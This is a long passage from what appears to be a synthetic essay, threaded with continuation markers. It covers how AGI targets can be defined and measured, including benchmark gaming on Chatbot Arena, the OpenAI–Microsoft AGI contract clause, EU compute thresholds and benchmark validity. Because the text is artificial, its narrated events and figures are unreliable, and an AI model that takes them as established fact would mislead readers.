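Here π_i is the strength of model i, so a model with a strength of 3 should beat a model with a strength of 1 in three votes out of four. Users write new prompts for the Arena every day, but they often ask the same things, so it is easier to prepare for than one would expect. In January 2025, 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word.

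To see how much preparation would help, Singh and colleagues gave three copies of a small language model the same amount of training but varied the share of data from the Arena. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o to judge their answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam from outside the Arena.

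| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly. Some of the gain may still be real, since the Arena's prompts come from actual users, who benefit from better answers. MMLU is also only one outside test, and practice at conversation would probably not add much factual knowledge. Still, the experiment shows that a model can improve greatly on the measure people are tracking without improving on another measure of general ability.

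Developers can also raise a score without changing the model. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model in the Arena under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was due to chance, but a company that could withdraw the lower score would gain 17 points. Meta privately tested 27 variants on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. If the scores of identical models vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is roughly what the reported margins of error suggest, the best of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average.

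Most of the study's lead researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, so they had an interest in the result. They disclosed this, and the experiment with identical copies would be easy for others to repeat. The researchers recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many variants a company can test in private.

The same pressures apply to a target for AGI, probably more strongly because the reward is greater. Keeping the tasks secret stops developers from training on them, but not from training on similar tasks or picking the luckiest of many attempts. The best protection is to compare the score with results that developers had no reason to aim at, as Singh and colleagues did with MMLU.

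### Fixed tests and moving ones

Targets also become less useful over time if their tasks stay the same, because the tasks leak into training data and the best systems eventually saturate them. This is why the ARC-AGI series is on its third version. But if the tasks keep changing, scores from different years may not be comparable.

The Arena has this second problem. The share of its prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of such a change with four invented models and tasks that gradually shifted from one kind to another. Model B beat model D 90 per cent of the time on the first kind but only 20 per cent on the second. When they retired D halfway through, it kept a rating based mostly on the tasks it was bad at, and the final ranking differed from the one in which all four models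 kept playing. One of the main benefits of stipulation is that it allows results to be compared across years, but this requires either the same tasks or a set of systems that have taken both the old and the new ones.

### When the definition is nothing more than the test

Goodhart's law and ageing are problems with particular tests, and better tests can reduce them. Strict operationalism has a deeper problem because it makes a test valid by definition. Suppose a company defines AGI as a score of 100 on its exam, and a model then scores 100 but can't remember what its user said yesterday. Under that definition, the memory failure can't count as evidence against the exam.

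The company could not improve the exam either. If it added a memory test, the new score would define a different concept, so neither version could be a better measure of the same thing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bridgman's early ideas as still having potential, including his idea of asking where a measuring procedure stops working. Chang (2019), in *Notes to Operationalism*, quotes Bridgman asking what it means to say that an electron in a collision comes to rest in 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. Bridgman answered that such short times have meaning only through equations whose validity was itself in doubt. METR's highest time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, more than 270 hours, has a similar problem because it depends on extending a fitted curve far beyond the length of most of the tasks.

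Psychologists have also argued about whether an operational definition may create a new concept or should only measure an existing one. Green discusses this dispute in *Operationism again*. A target for AGI matters only if it measures something people already care about, so they are entitled to say when it fails to measure that.

### Keeping the concept open

The best argument for leaving general intelligence contested is that researchers can still judge a test inadequate after a machine passes it. If AI researchers had adopted Turing's game in 1950 as the permanent meaning of machine intelligence, they would have had to accept in 2025 that GPT-4.5 was intelligent because it could pass as a shy young person for five minutes. Because they had kept a broader idea in mind, they could conclude that the game had missed something and look for what it was.

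*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* describes a similar argument about privacy. Deirdre Mulligan and colleagues hold that disagreement over what privacy means is useful because it lets the concept adapt as technology and society change. A definition written when the main threat was somebody opening letters would have helped little with location tracking. General intelligence may need the same flexibility, since nobody in 1950 could have listed all the ways a machine might be capable and still fall short.

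The drawback of an open concept is that it never settles whether a system qualifies. With no fixed standard, an enthusiast can set it as low as what the newest model already does, and a sceptic can set it as high as whatever the model still can't do. Open concepts also make it easy for people to think they agree when they don't. Of two people who both expect "AGI by 2030", one may be expecting a good office assistant and the other the end of paid work.

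Whether the vagueness of AGI matters may depend on how close AI is to reaching it. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI with the destination of a drive to the San Francisco Bay Area. A driver leaving Chicago heads west whether the final stop is Oakland or San Jose, so the vagueness matters only on arrival.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She thinks the term was useful when all AI systems were far from the cloud, but today's best systems are inside it, meeting some people's definitions and falling well short of others'. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. But it is far better at some things than others, so it could meet some definitions long before the rest.

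The disputes over Astra support Toner, and so do the forecasts. The Metaculus date for general AI and the expert panel's date for AI beating professionals at office work are about twenty years apart, which is too far for Irving's comparison of targets to neighbouring towns. The comparison still holds for someone who only needs a direction, such as a student deciding whether to learn about AI at all.

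### Giving up AGI as a goal

Some researchers would rather drop the concept of AGI than define it or argue about it. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AGI with the goal of the Manhattan Project, which made sense as a milestone because nobody could doubt whether a bomb had exploded and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI would give businesses or governments no reason to act differently.

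Narayanan and Kapoor think every type of definition fails. OpenAI's economic definition concerns AI's effects, which are what matter to them, but whether a system meets it depends on the world as much as on the system. For example, an AI can't outperform medical researchers if society rightly refuses to let it run large experiments on people. Definitions based on humanlike understanding depend on internal processes that are hard to observe. Definitions based on benchmarks are easy to apply, but they encourage developers to raise scores without making systems more useful. They conclude that we can recognise AGI only in retrospect, because it matters for its effects and those depend on how people use it.

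This is a good argument against treating a declaration of AGI as an event in itself. When Brockman and Huang made theirs in September 2026, real interest rates barely moved. But Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a forecast that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did, which a reader may well reject. They concede that AI might greatly speed up its own development, and they want early warning systems for that. Those systems need thresholds, so the argument counts against using AGI as one but leaves room for more specific ones.

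*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* reaches a similar position out of concern about how researchers choose their goals. It argues that the shared word "AGI" hides disagreement, and that the promise of a general system lets developers put off deciding what the system is for. It calls this "generality debt", because deciding gets harder the longer they wait. It recommends that researchers state highly specific goals, pursue many at once, and involve more communities and disciplines in choosing them.

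The paper gives two reasons to doubt that a better definition of AGI would solve these problems, though it can't rule out that one would. People want AGI to be a single unifying goal, which conflicts with pursuing many, and the term attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it. If the field must have one overall goal, the paper proposes supporting and benefiting human beings, but that goal is at least as contested as AGI and harder to measure. The paper's recommendation to be specific is more persuasive, and it amounts to a call for more stipulated targets with less grand names. Toner similarly suggests separate milestones, including AI research without human help, AI that adapts as well as people do, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

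In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, propose replacing AGI as a goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence. They define this as the ability to learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and to acquire useful skills that people lack. They argue that human intelligence is not general, because people are good at what evolution required of them and poor at much else. In their view, people don't notice this because they compare themselves with one another. Magnus Carlsen, for example, seems brilliant at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him.

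They require a useful goal to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. They reject the thirty-three researchers' definition as inconsistent, because it counts matching an adult as "general", and OpenAI's as impossible to assess, because assessing it would take an ever-growing set of tests. They also reject Chollet's as inconsistent, although it already measures how efficiently a system learns.

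Their own goal, measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, does poorly on the last requirement. Someone still has to decide which tasks are important, how to compare adapting to a new language with adapting to a new machine tool, and how fast is fast enough. The charge of inconsistency is also largely about the term "general intelligence". The thirty-three researchers state what they mean by it, and their battery would measure the same things under another name. The useful part of the adaptation proposal is its emphasis on learning, which could guide research without replacing every other target.

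A target that is easy to count can have the same gap. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) proposes counting the settings that people have to choose for a system, such as how fast it learns during training, and reducing that number to zero. The system must also perform competitively across a diverse range of tasks, so someone still has to decide which tasks to include.

### Is a system general only relative to a set of tasks?

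Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this question has no neutral answer, so "this system is AGI" has no meaning until someone specifies the tasks. Majumdar writes the claim as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). Here A is the system, T is a set of tasks, μ is a distribution that gives the probability of each task coming up, Π measures performance, and B is the budget of computing power, time and other resources. A system has to satisfy nine conditions to qualify. The condition for breadth is:

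P(Π ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, for a task drawn at random from μ

With θ = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, for example, the system must score at least 0.8 on at least 95 per cent of tasks.

Majumdar proves that generality depends on the distribution by taking one task the system does well and one it does badly. The system can qualify as general if the distribution contains only the first task, but fails if it contains only the second. The proof is valid but has little bearing on realistic disputes, because nobody would test general intelligence with a single task. Majumdar also proves that a system's lowest average score over all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task. Being general under every distribution would therefore require being good at every task, which no person is.

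The paper also claims in its abstract that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can make a system lose its status as AGI. The theorem behind it is weaker, since it requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 5 per cent of tasks and the system fails on 1 per cent. If someone replaces four of every 100 tasks with ones the system can't do, it fails on at most 5 per cent and still qualifies. Only a system already at the limit could lose its status through an arbitrarily small change.

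A modest version of Majumdar's main conclusion, that a claim about AGI should specify its tasks and resources, is still sound. It supports stipulating targets but gives no reason to think that general intelligence is an illusion. People also don't have to agree on one task distribution. Majumdar allows claims about a restricted class of distributions, and sometimes all the reasonable ones lead to the same conclusion. For example, reweighting the domains of the thirty-three researchers' battery changes GPT-5's score, but no weighting that gave long-term storage any weight could have raised it to 100.

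Majumdar also argues, from classic results in logic, that no computer program can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is AGI. Those results concern a procedure that must be right about every possible system, so testers can still estimate how one system performs. If it succeeds on all 300 tasks drawn at random from the declared distribution, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on no more than about 1 per cent of such tasks.

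Goldfeder and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk dispute the claim that people are not general. They object that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides could be right, because only the objection assumes unlimited resources.

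*Extended Intelligence* (2022) presents an earlier version of the relativity view, in which intelligence is a property of an agent in a context. Its example is Otto, who finds the way better with a notebook than without one. One objection is that any change of context, however small, would produce a different kind of intelligence, just as every new procedure gave Bridgman a new concept. The paper answers this with a comparison to curve fitting, where a researcher lets some quantities vary and holds others fixed. A declared target does this for AGI. It might fix the tools and the time limit, for instance, and let the subject matter vary, so that results on law and on gardening count as evidence about the same kind of intelligence.

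### How thermometers improved

A target can be definite at any given time and still be open to correction. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how physicists managed this with temperature. To test whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed to know the true temperature, which they could measure only with a thermometer. The reading also depended on the liquid used. If a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer both read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, the alcohol one will read only about 44 when the mercury one reads 50.

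Physicists started with the sensation of warmth, which was reliable enough to show that readings on early instruments rose when things got hotter. They then used the instruments to correct the sensation. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but the thermometer reading is the same. Even the boiling point needed correcting, because it varies with air pressure and the vessel. In 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended placing the thermometer in the steam instead of the water, at a standard pressure.

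In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them with air of different densities, so he preferred air. William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) later based a definition of temperature on the theory of heat. Physicists used his definition to correct air thermometers, though each earlier standard had been good enough to help develop the next.

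Regnault's check would work for AGI targets. Two teams could write separate sets of tasks from the same specification and give both to the same systems. If a system passed one set and failed the other by a wide margin, the target would be unreliable, whatever general intelligence is. Agreement between the two sets would not prove that the target measured the right thing, since both teams might have left out memory, for example.

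The research funder with the invented exam could also publish a rule for revising it before testing anybody. The rule might require a new edition when tasks leak, when the best systems score above 95 per cent, or when scores on two independently written sets of tasks differ by more than five points. The funder would run the old and new editions on the same people and systems, as METR did with some models when it enlarged its suite, and earlier verdicts would still hold for the editions they were based on. Claims could then be settled under the current edition, and nobody could change the standard just because they disliked a result. No rule can anticipate every defect, so somebody would still need the authority to make unplanned corrections and the duty to explain them.

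The comparison with thermometers fails in some important ways. Developers train models to do well on tests, whereas the boiling point of water doesn't respond to anyone's incentives. Temperature also turned out to be a single quantity, so different instruments could converge on it. General intelligence may be several quantities, in which case the results of learning tests and paid-work tests could diverge further as the tests improve. Physicists eventually had a theory they could use to determine which thermometer was wrong. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that AI evaluations often rely on ad hoc measures without any such theory.

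Another difference, Nguyen points out, is that AI researchers create the things they study. The water Regnault heated was the same as his predecessors', but each generation of models has new abilities and new ways to fail. Later editions of an AGI target may therefore correct the mistakes of earlier ones without ever converging on a final measure.

### Matching the target to the purpose

Todd writes that definitions help us identify important concepts, and which concept is important depends on what somebody is trying to do.

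| Purpose | Suitable kind of target | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models across years | An open-ended scale, with some systems tested on both old and new tasks | A natural finishing line |
| Find out what a system lacks | A profile of separate abilities | A single verdict |
| Direct research towards a missing ability | Hidden tasks that test it, replaced when systems saturate them | Easy comparison between editions |
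| Give early warning of a danger | A specific ability, with a threshold low enough to be met too soon | Freedom from false alarms |
| Decide whether to use AI for a job | A trial on that job's own work | Evidence about other jobs |
| Settle a bet or a contract | Fixed conditions, a named judge and no changes before the verdict | The chance to correct a bad test midway |
| Forecast progress | Several targets of different difficulty, each with exact criteria | One date for AGI |
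| Discuss whether machines think as generally as people do | The contested concept, with several measures as evidence | A final answer |

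## What happens when contracts and laws depend on the target?

For almost seven years, OpenAI's contract with its largest investor, Microsoft, depended on when OpenAI built AGI. Microsoft could use and sell only the OpenAI technology that came before AGI. The companies later changed who would decide whether OpenAI had built AGI and, according to press reports, the test for it. In April 2026 they stopped tying payments to AGI. The European Union's AI Act instead regulates "general-purpose" models and relies on the amount of computation used in training to identify them.

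### The AGI clause

The definition came from OpenAI's April 2018 charter, which refers to systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies described the deal from then on. When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment in July 2019, it said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies".

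The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page document defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system" that meets the charter's condition. The charter uses the plural "systems", so a collection of separate programs for law, accounting and design might satisfy it but not the contract, which, read literally, requires one system.

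| Version | What someone had to measure | Who decided | What an AGI verdict would change | Source of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Performance at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence would not cover the AGI | Court exhibit and OpenAI's statements |
| 2023 | Also the ability to earn about $100 billion | OpenAI | Microsoft could lose rights | Press reports |
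| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Revenue sharing and some of Microsoft's rights would end | Published summary |
| April 2026 | Nothing | Nobody | No effect on payments | Published summary |

In 2023 VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had said the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI. The definition was of little help in making that decision. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that many jobs are hard to value economically, and that a system's performance at work may be impossible to measure until people deploy it.

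The board also had an interest in whether OpenAI had reached AGI, because declaring it would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology from Microsoft. Microsoft gained from every year without a declaration. Fortune (2025) describes the board's power to declare AGI as a possible source of leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early.

### A hundred billion dollars

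In December 2024 The Information reported a more concrete condition. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Willison asks whether this meant that AGI was $100 billion in profit. But "only when" makes the profit condition necessary but not sufficient, and The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an addition to the older definition.

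Court documents later confirmed that Microsoft had a target of roughly this size. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports the figure, which comes from planning documents of early 2023 and was the target return on an investment of about $13 billion. This makes The Information's account more plausible, but a target return is not a test for AGI.

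Accountants can measure profit, and a profit condition would have protected Microsoft from losing its rights before OpenAI could repay it. But profit is a poor proxy for general intelligence. Two companies with equally capable AGIs might undercut each other's prices until neither made much money, while a company with a monopoly on one narrow product could be very profitable.

The phrase "ability to generate" is also open to dispute. OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, but it could have claimed much earlier that a new system could earn the money. The parties would then have argued about a business forecast rather than about intelligence.

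The threshold may have risen over time. According to California Insider, Microsoft's target was due to grow by 20 per cent a year from 2025, on top of inflation. Before inflation, $92 billion becomes about $110 billion after one increase and $191 billion after four. If the AGI condition followed the investors' entitlement, the threshold would more than double after four increases without any change in what a machine had to do.

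Investors had reason to dislike any version of the clause, because it threatened their rights just when the technology became most valuable. Data Center Dynamics, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI discussed removing it to attract more investment. Altman said the founders had no idea how much capital they would need.

### A panel of experts

OpenAI (2025) summarized new terms that October. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Verification would end the companies' revenue sharing. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if they were AGI, so it had less to lose from verification than it would have had from a declaration under the earlier terms.

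The panel was a clear improvement on letting OpenAI decide alone. However, the companies did not publish the definition the panel would apply, how they would choose the experts, what evidence the experts would examine, how many would have to agree, or whether either company could appeal.

On 27 February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same". Outsiders still can't read that definition, because nobody has published the full 2025 agreement. The 2019 contract doesn't settle what the definition is, since the reported profit condition came later.

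Another large deal may have contained a similar condition. Two days before the joint statement, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information about terms still under negotiation. Under those terms, Amazon would invest $15 billion at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing.

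GeekWire then examined the filings for the completed deal. The triggers in them include a listing and a "Mandatory Funding Event," after which Amazon must buy its remaining shares within five business days. The definition of that event is redacted, so the public can't tell whether it relates to AGI.

### Dates in place of AGI

The agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April replaced the uncertain event with dates. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but the total would be capped. Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. Microsoft would also stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

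The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technological progress that the clause no longer applied, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that both the panel and any duty to announce AGI had been removed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

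Reporting suggests that the difficulty of defining AGI only partly explains why the clause failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, traces the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would break their existing contract. A perfect test for AGI would not have resolved that conflict. The change also benefited both companies, since OpenAI could sell through any cloud provider and Microsoft no longer risked losing its payments if AGI was declared.

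Just over four months later, Brockman ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era." His statement had no effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft under the April terms, but under the October 2025 terms, the companies might have had to decide whether it was a declaration for the panel to verify.

### How the EU uses computing power

A company's duties under the EU's AI Act depend on whether its model is "general-purpose" and whether it poses "systemic risk". Neither category requires human-level ability. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, as of April 2026, gives each category a threshold for the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) used in training.

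| Training compute | Classification | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²³ operations | General-purpose, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Document the model, follow copyright law and summarise the training data |
| Above 10²⁵ operations | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft |

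The lower threshold is only indicative. A model above it may, in exceptional cases, fall outside the category if it lacks significant generality, and a model below it may qualify if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission set the threshold in guidelines that are not legally binding, but it bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

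Compute is easy to check because a developer can calculate it from ordinary records. For a typical language model, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. PPC Land reports that one of the Commission's reference models has 3.8 billion parameters and learned from 3.3 trillion tokens. For this model, the formula gives 7.5 × 10²² operations, which matches the Commission's figure.

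An auditor can also check a reported total of operations against the hardware used. Another reference model took 370,000 hours of chip time and 6.5 × 10²³ operations, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. If a company reported a far lower total for the same chips and hours, the auditor would have reason to ask why.

Neither calculation needs a test, a human baseline or a harness. A developer can also do either one before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. The law can therefore require early notice. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the upper threshold or the provider learns that it will.

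But compute measures an input to training rather than the resulting capability. The second reference model has about a quarter as many parameters as the first and used more than eight times as much compute. These figures don't establish which is more capable, because capability also depends on the data and the training method. Changes made after training matter too. A different harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without any change in its training compute.

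The upper threshold also becomes outdated as AI improves, because it stands in for abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If the leading models use four times as much training compute each year, they will use 64 times as much after three years. A model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ operations would then be far behind them but still above the threshold.

Better methods cause the opposite error. If the compute needed for a given ability halves each year, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train to that ability takes 1.25 × 10²⁴ three years later. A model could then have the ability that originally worried regulators but fall well below the threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore become too high to identify a particular danger, even when it is also too low to identify the leading models.

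The law provides for cases where the threshold wrongly includes or excludes a model. When a provider notifies the Commission that a model has passed 10²⁵ operations, the provider can argue that the model lacks the abilities of the most advanced ones, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

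The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules by keeping training just below 10²⁵ operations.

Unlike a successful rebuttal, which affects only one model, changing a threshold affects every model. The Commission's draft guidelines proposed 10²² operations as the lower threshold, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). After a public consultation, the final version raised it tenfold, to 10²³. The reference model with 7.5 × 10²² operations is above the draft threshold but below the final one. The Commission must also adjust the upper threshold when technological developments require it.

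### Judges, appeals and review dates

Anyone setting up a judge has to decide who appoints it and who can ask it to act. OpenAI and Microsoft could each have named one expert and let those two choose a third, as parties to arbitration often do. According to the published summary of their terms, the panel was to verify a declaration that OpenAI had already made. It could reject a premature claim, but the summary mentioned no power to act if OpenAI built AGI without declaring it.

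That gap mattered little to Microsoft, which did not want AGI declared, but under a safety law a company might stay silent to avoid new duties. The Commission's power to designate a model on its own initiative is therefore worth copying. The Commission also writes the guidelines and decides on rebuttals, so it helps that the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over what the Act means.

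An appeal needs a rule for what happens while it is pending. Under the EU's rules, a provider gains little by making a weak argument, because a rejection leaves it responsible for the whole period. A contract could also discourage weak arguments by putting disputed payments in a separate account. If OpenAI owed a hypothetical $5 billion a year and the experts took six months to decide, the account would hold $2.5 billion for whichever company won.

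The 2025 agreement also had end dates, 2030 for research rights and 2032 for models and products, which limited how long the parties would have to argue about AGI but didn't improve the test. To improve it, the parties need to set a date for reviewing the definition, with any change applying only to later claims.

Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have set another goal without first defining it. They want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and, The Decoder reports, will "define what that means" at that point. Leaving the definition until later is harmless for an aspiration but would be unacceptable in a contract, because one party could fit the definition to whatever it had built.

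The Commission has a duty to adjust the 10²⁵ threshold, but its FAQ gives no fixed date for doing so. An annual review could report how many models above the threshold are no longer among the most advanced, and how many models below it are among the most advanced. If the first number rose, that would be a reason to raise the threshold, and if the second rose, a reason to lower it. If both rose, no single amount of compute would separate the most advanced models from the rest, and the Commission would have to rely more on testing what the models can do.

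## How should a measure of progress be labelled?

Most people who follow AI progress see only a name and a number, such as an "AGI Score" of 57 per cent, and have to guess from the name what the number measures. Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes*, call it a nominal fallacy to assume that a measure's name reveals what it measures. A good label makes readers less likely to make this mistake.

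### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists distinguish two versions of the mistake. The *jingle fallacy*, which they credit to Edward Thorndike, is to assume that two measures with the same name measure the same thing. The *jangle fallacy* is to assume that measures with different names measure different things. Elson and colleagues found 15 different tests called "job satisfaction scale" in one database, which invites the jingle fallacy. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) illustrates the jangle fallacy with the statement "I finish whatever I begin", which can serve as a measure of either grit or conscientiousness.

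Two tests with the same name can have little in common, and nobody could tell this from the name alone. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* describes two widely used tests of "reading comprehension" whose scores correlated at only 0.21 in one study and 0.15 in another. At a correlation of 0.21, one score accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the other. The readers ranged from average to very skilled, and leaving out poor readers tends to lower a correlation, so the tests may agree better in the whole population.

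Figures for progress toward AGI can also be misread. GPT-5 has an "AGI Score" of 57 per cent, while two versions of it solved about 18 and 10 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. The AGI Score and ARC-AGI-2 test different things, so these results don't conflict, though someone who saw only the figures might think they did.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers comes close to a jangle. "High-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labour" describe almost the same achievement, yet the forecasts for them were 69 years apart. A smaller example appears in the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues, who note that people often call working memory "short-term memory". If one article reports that a model has poor working memory and another reports poor short-term memory, both may be describing the same weakness.

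Jingle is the bigger danger for AGI, although psychologists have paid it less attention. *Beyond redundancy* explains that psychologists can detect redundant measures fairly easily with factor analysis and similar tools. These tools are less reliable for AI, where general progress can make even unrelated tests look redundant. Wulff and Mata propose using language models to compare the wording of test items, which could help with questionnaires but not with a wordless video game.

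Stipulating targets adds to the problem. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* describes "measurement by fiat", in which researchers define a concept by choosing how to measure it, and says this practice has led to many definitions sharing one term. Anyone can stipulate a target and call it AGI, so those who do should explain what it measures.

### What benchmark papers leave out

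Such accounts are often incomplete. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers published up to 2024 to 2,189, and a language model then screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. From these, 29 experts chose 445 and answered a set of questions about each one.

| What the paper included | Share of the 445 |
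|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions in the first row were of contested concepts, and only about 41 per cent of the papers gave a definition that is widely agreed.

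Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Test designers should define what they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, and choose tasks that represent the whole area. They should also disclose any reused material, check whether models have already seen the tasks, report uncertainty, study the errors, and justify their claims about what the test measures. One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics contest that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how a model copes with larger numbers.

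They also examine GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and find it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. Treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning is harder to justify. Models also did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because they had seen some of the originals in training.

A paper that omits validity evidence may still contain a good test, so *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far when it cites the review to conclude that the lack of such evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". The review's percentages are approximate, because most papers had one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out tests that companies release without peer review. Still, it shows that readers often can't find out from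 a benchmark's original paper what a score means.

### Matching a claim to its evidence

The same score can support a narrow claim but not a broad one. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) builds a framework around this point and quotes Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 remark that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Olawale Salaudeen, the paper's lead author, is also one of the thirty-three researchers behind the AGI Score.

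Salaudeen and colleagues think that solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is reasonable evidence that an AI system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons as well as a human expert, since expert reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking.

Their framework first separates claims about a *criterion*, which people can measure directly, from claims about a *construct*, which they can't. Accuracy on textbook questions is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. Every claim requires tasks that cover the relevant content and results that hold in other settings. If the claim is about a different criterion from the one measured, it also requires evidence that the measured criterion predicts the other. A claim about a construct needs the most support.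 The score should agree with other measures of the same ability, and it should not simply reflect something else, such as memorisation.

The table applies the framework to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

| Claim about Astra | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It would do about as well on other games of this type | Similar scores on new games by different designers |
| It can learn unfamiliar office software in as few steps as an employee | Results showing that game scores predict performance on software |
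| It learns new skills as efficiently as people do | Agreement with very different tests of learning, and a check that practice on similar games does not explain the score |

This approach lets researchers keep a useful test even if someone has exaggerated what it measures. However, the framework has no rule for how much evidence is enough. When Salaudeen and colleagues rated three claims based on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they called their ratings subjective. They also note that AI researchers have no explicit map of how abilities such as reasoning and learning relate to one another and to test results, which makes claims about such constructs hard to check.

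### Guidance published in 2026

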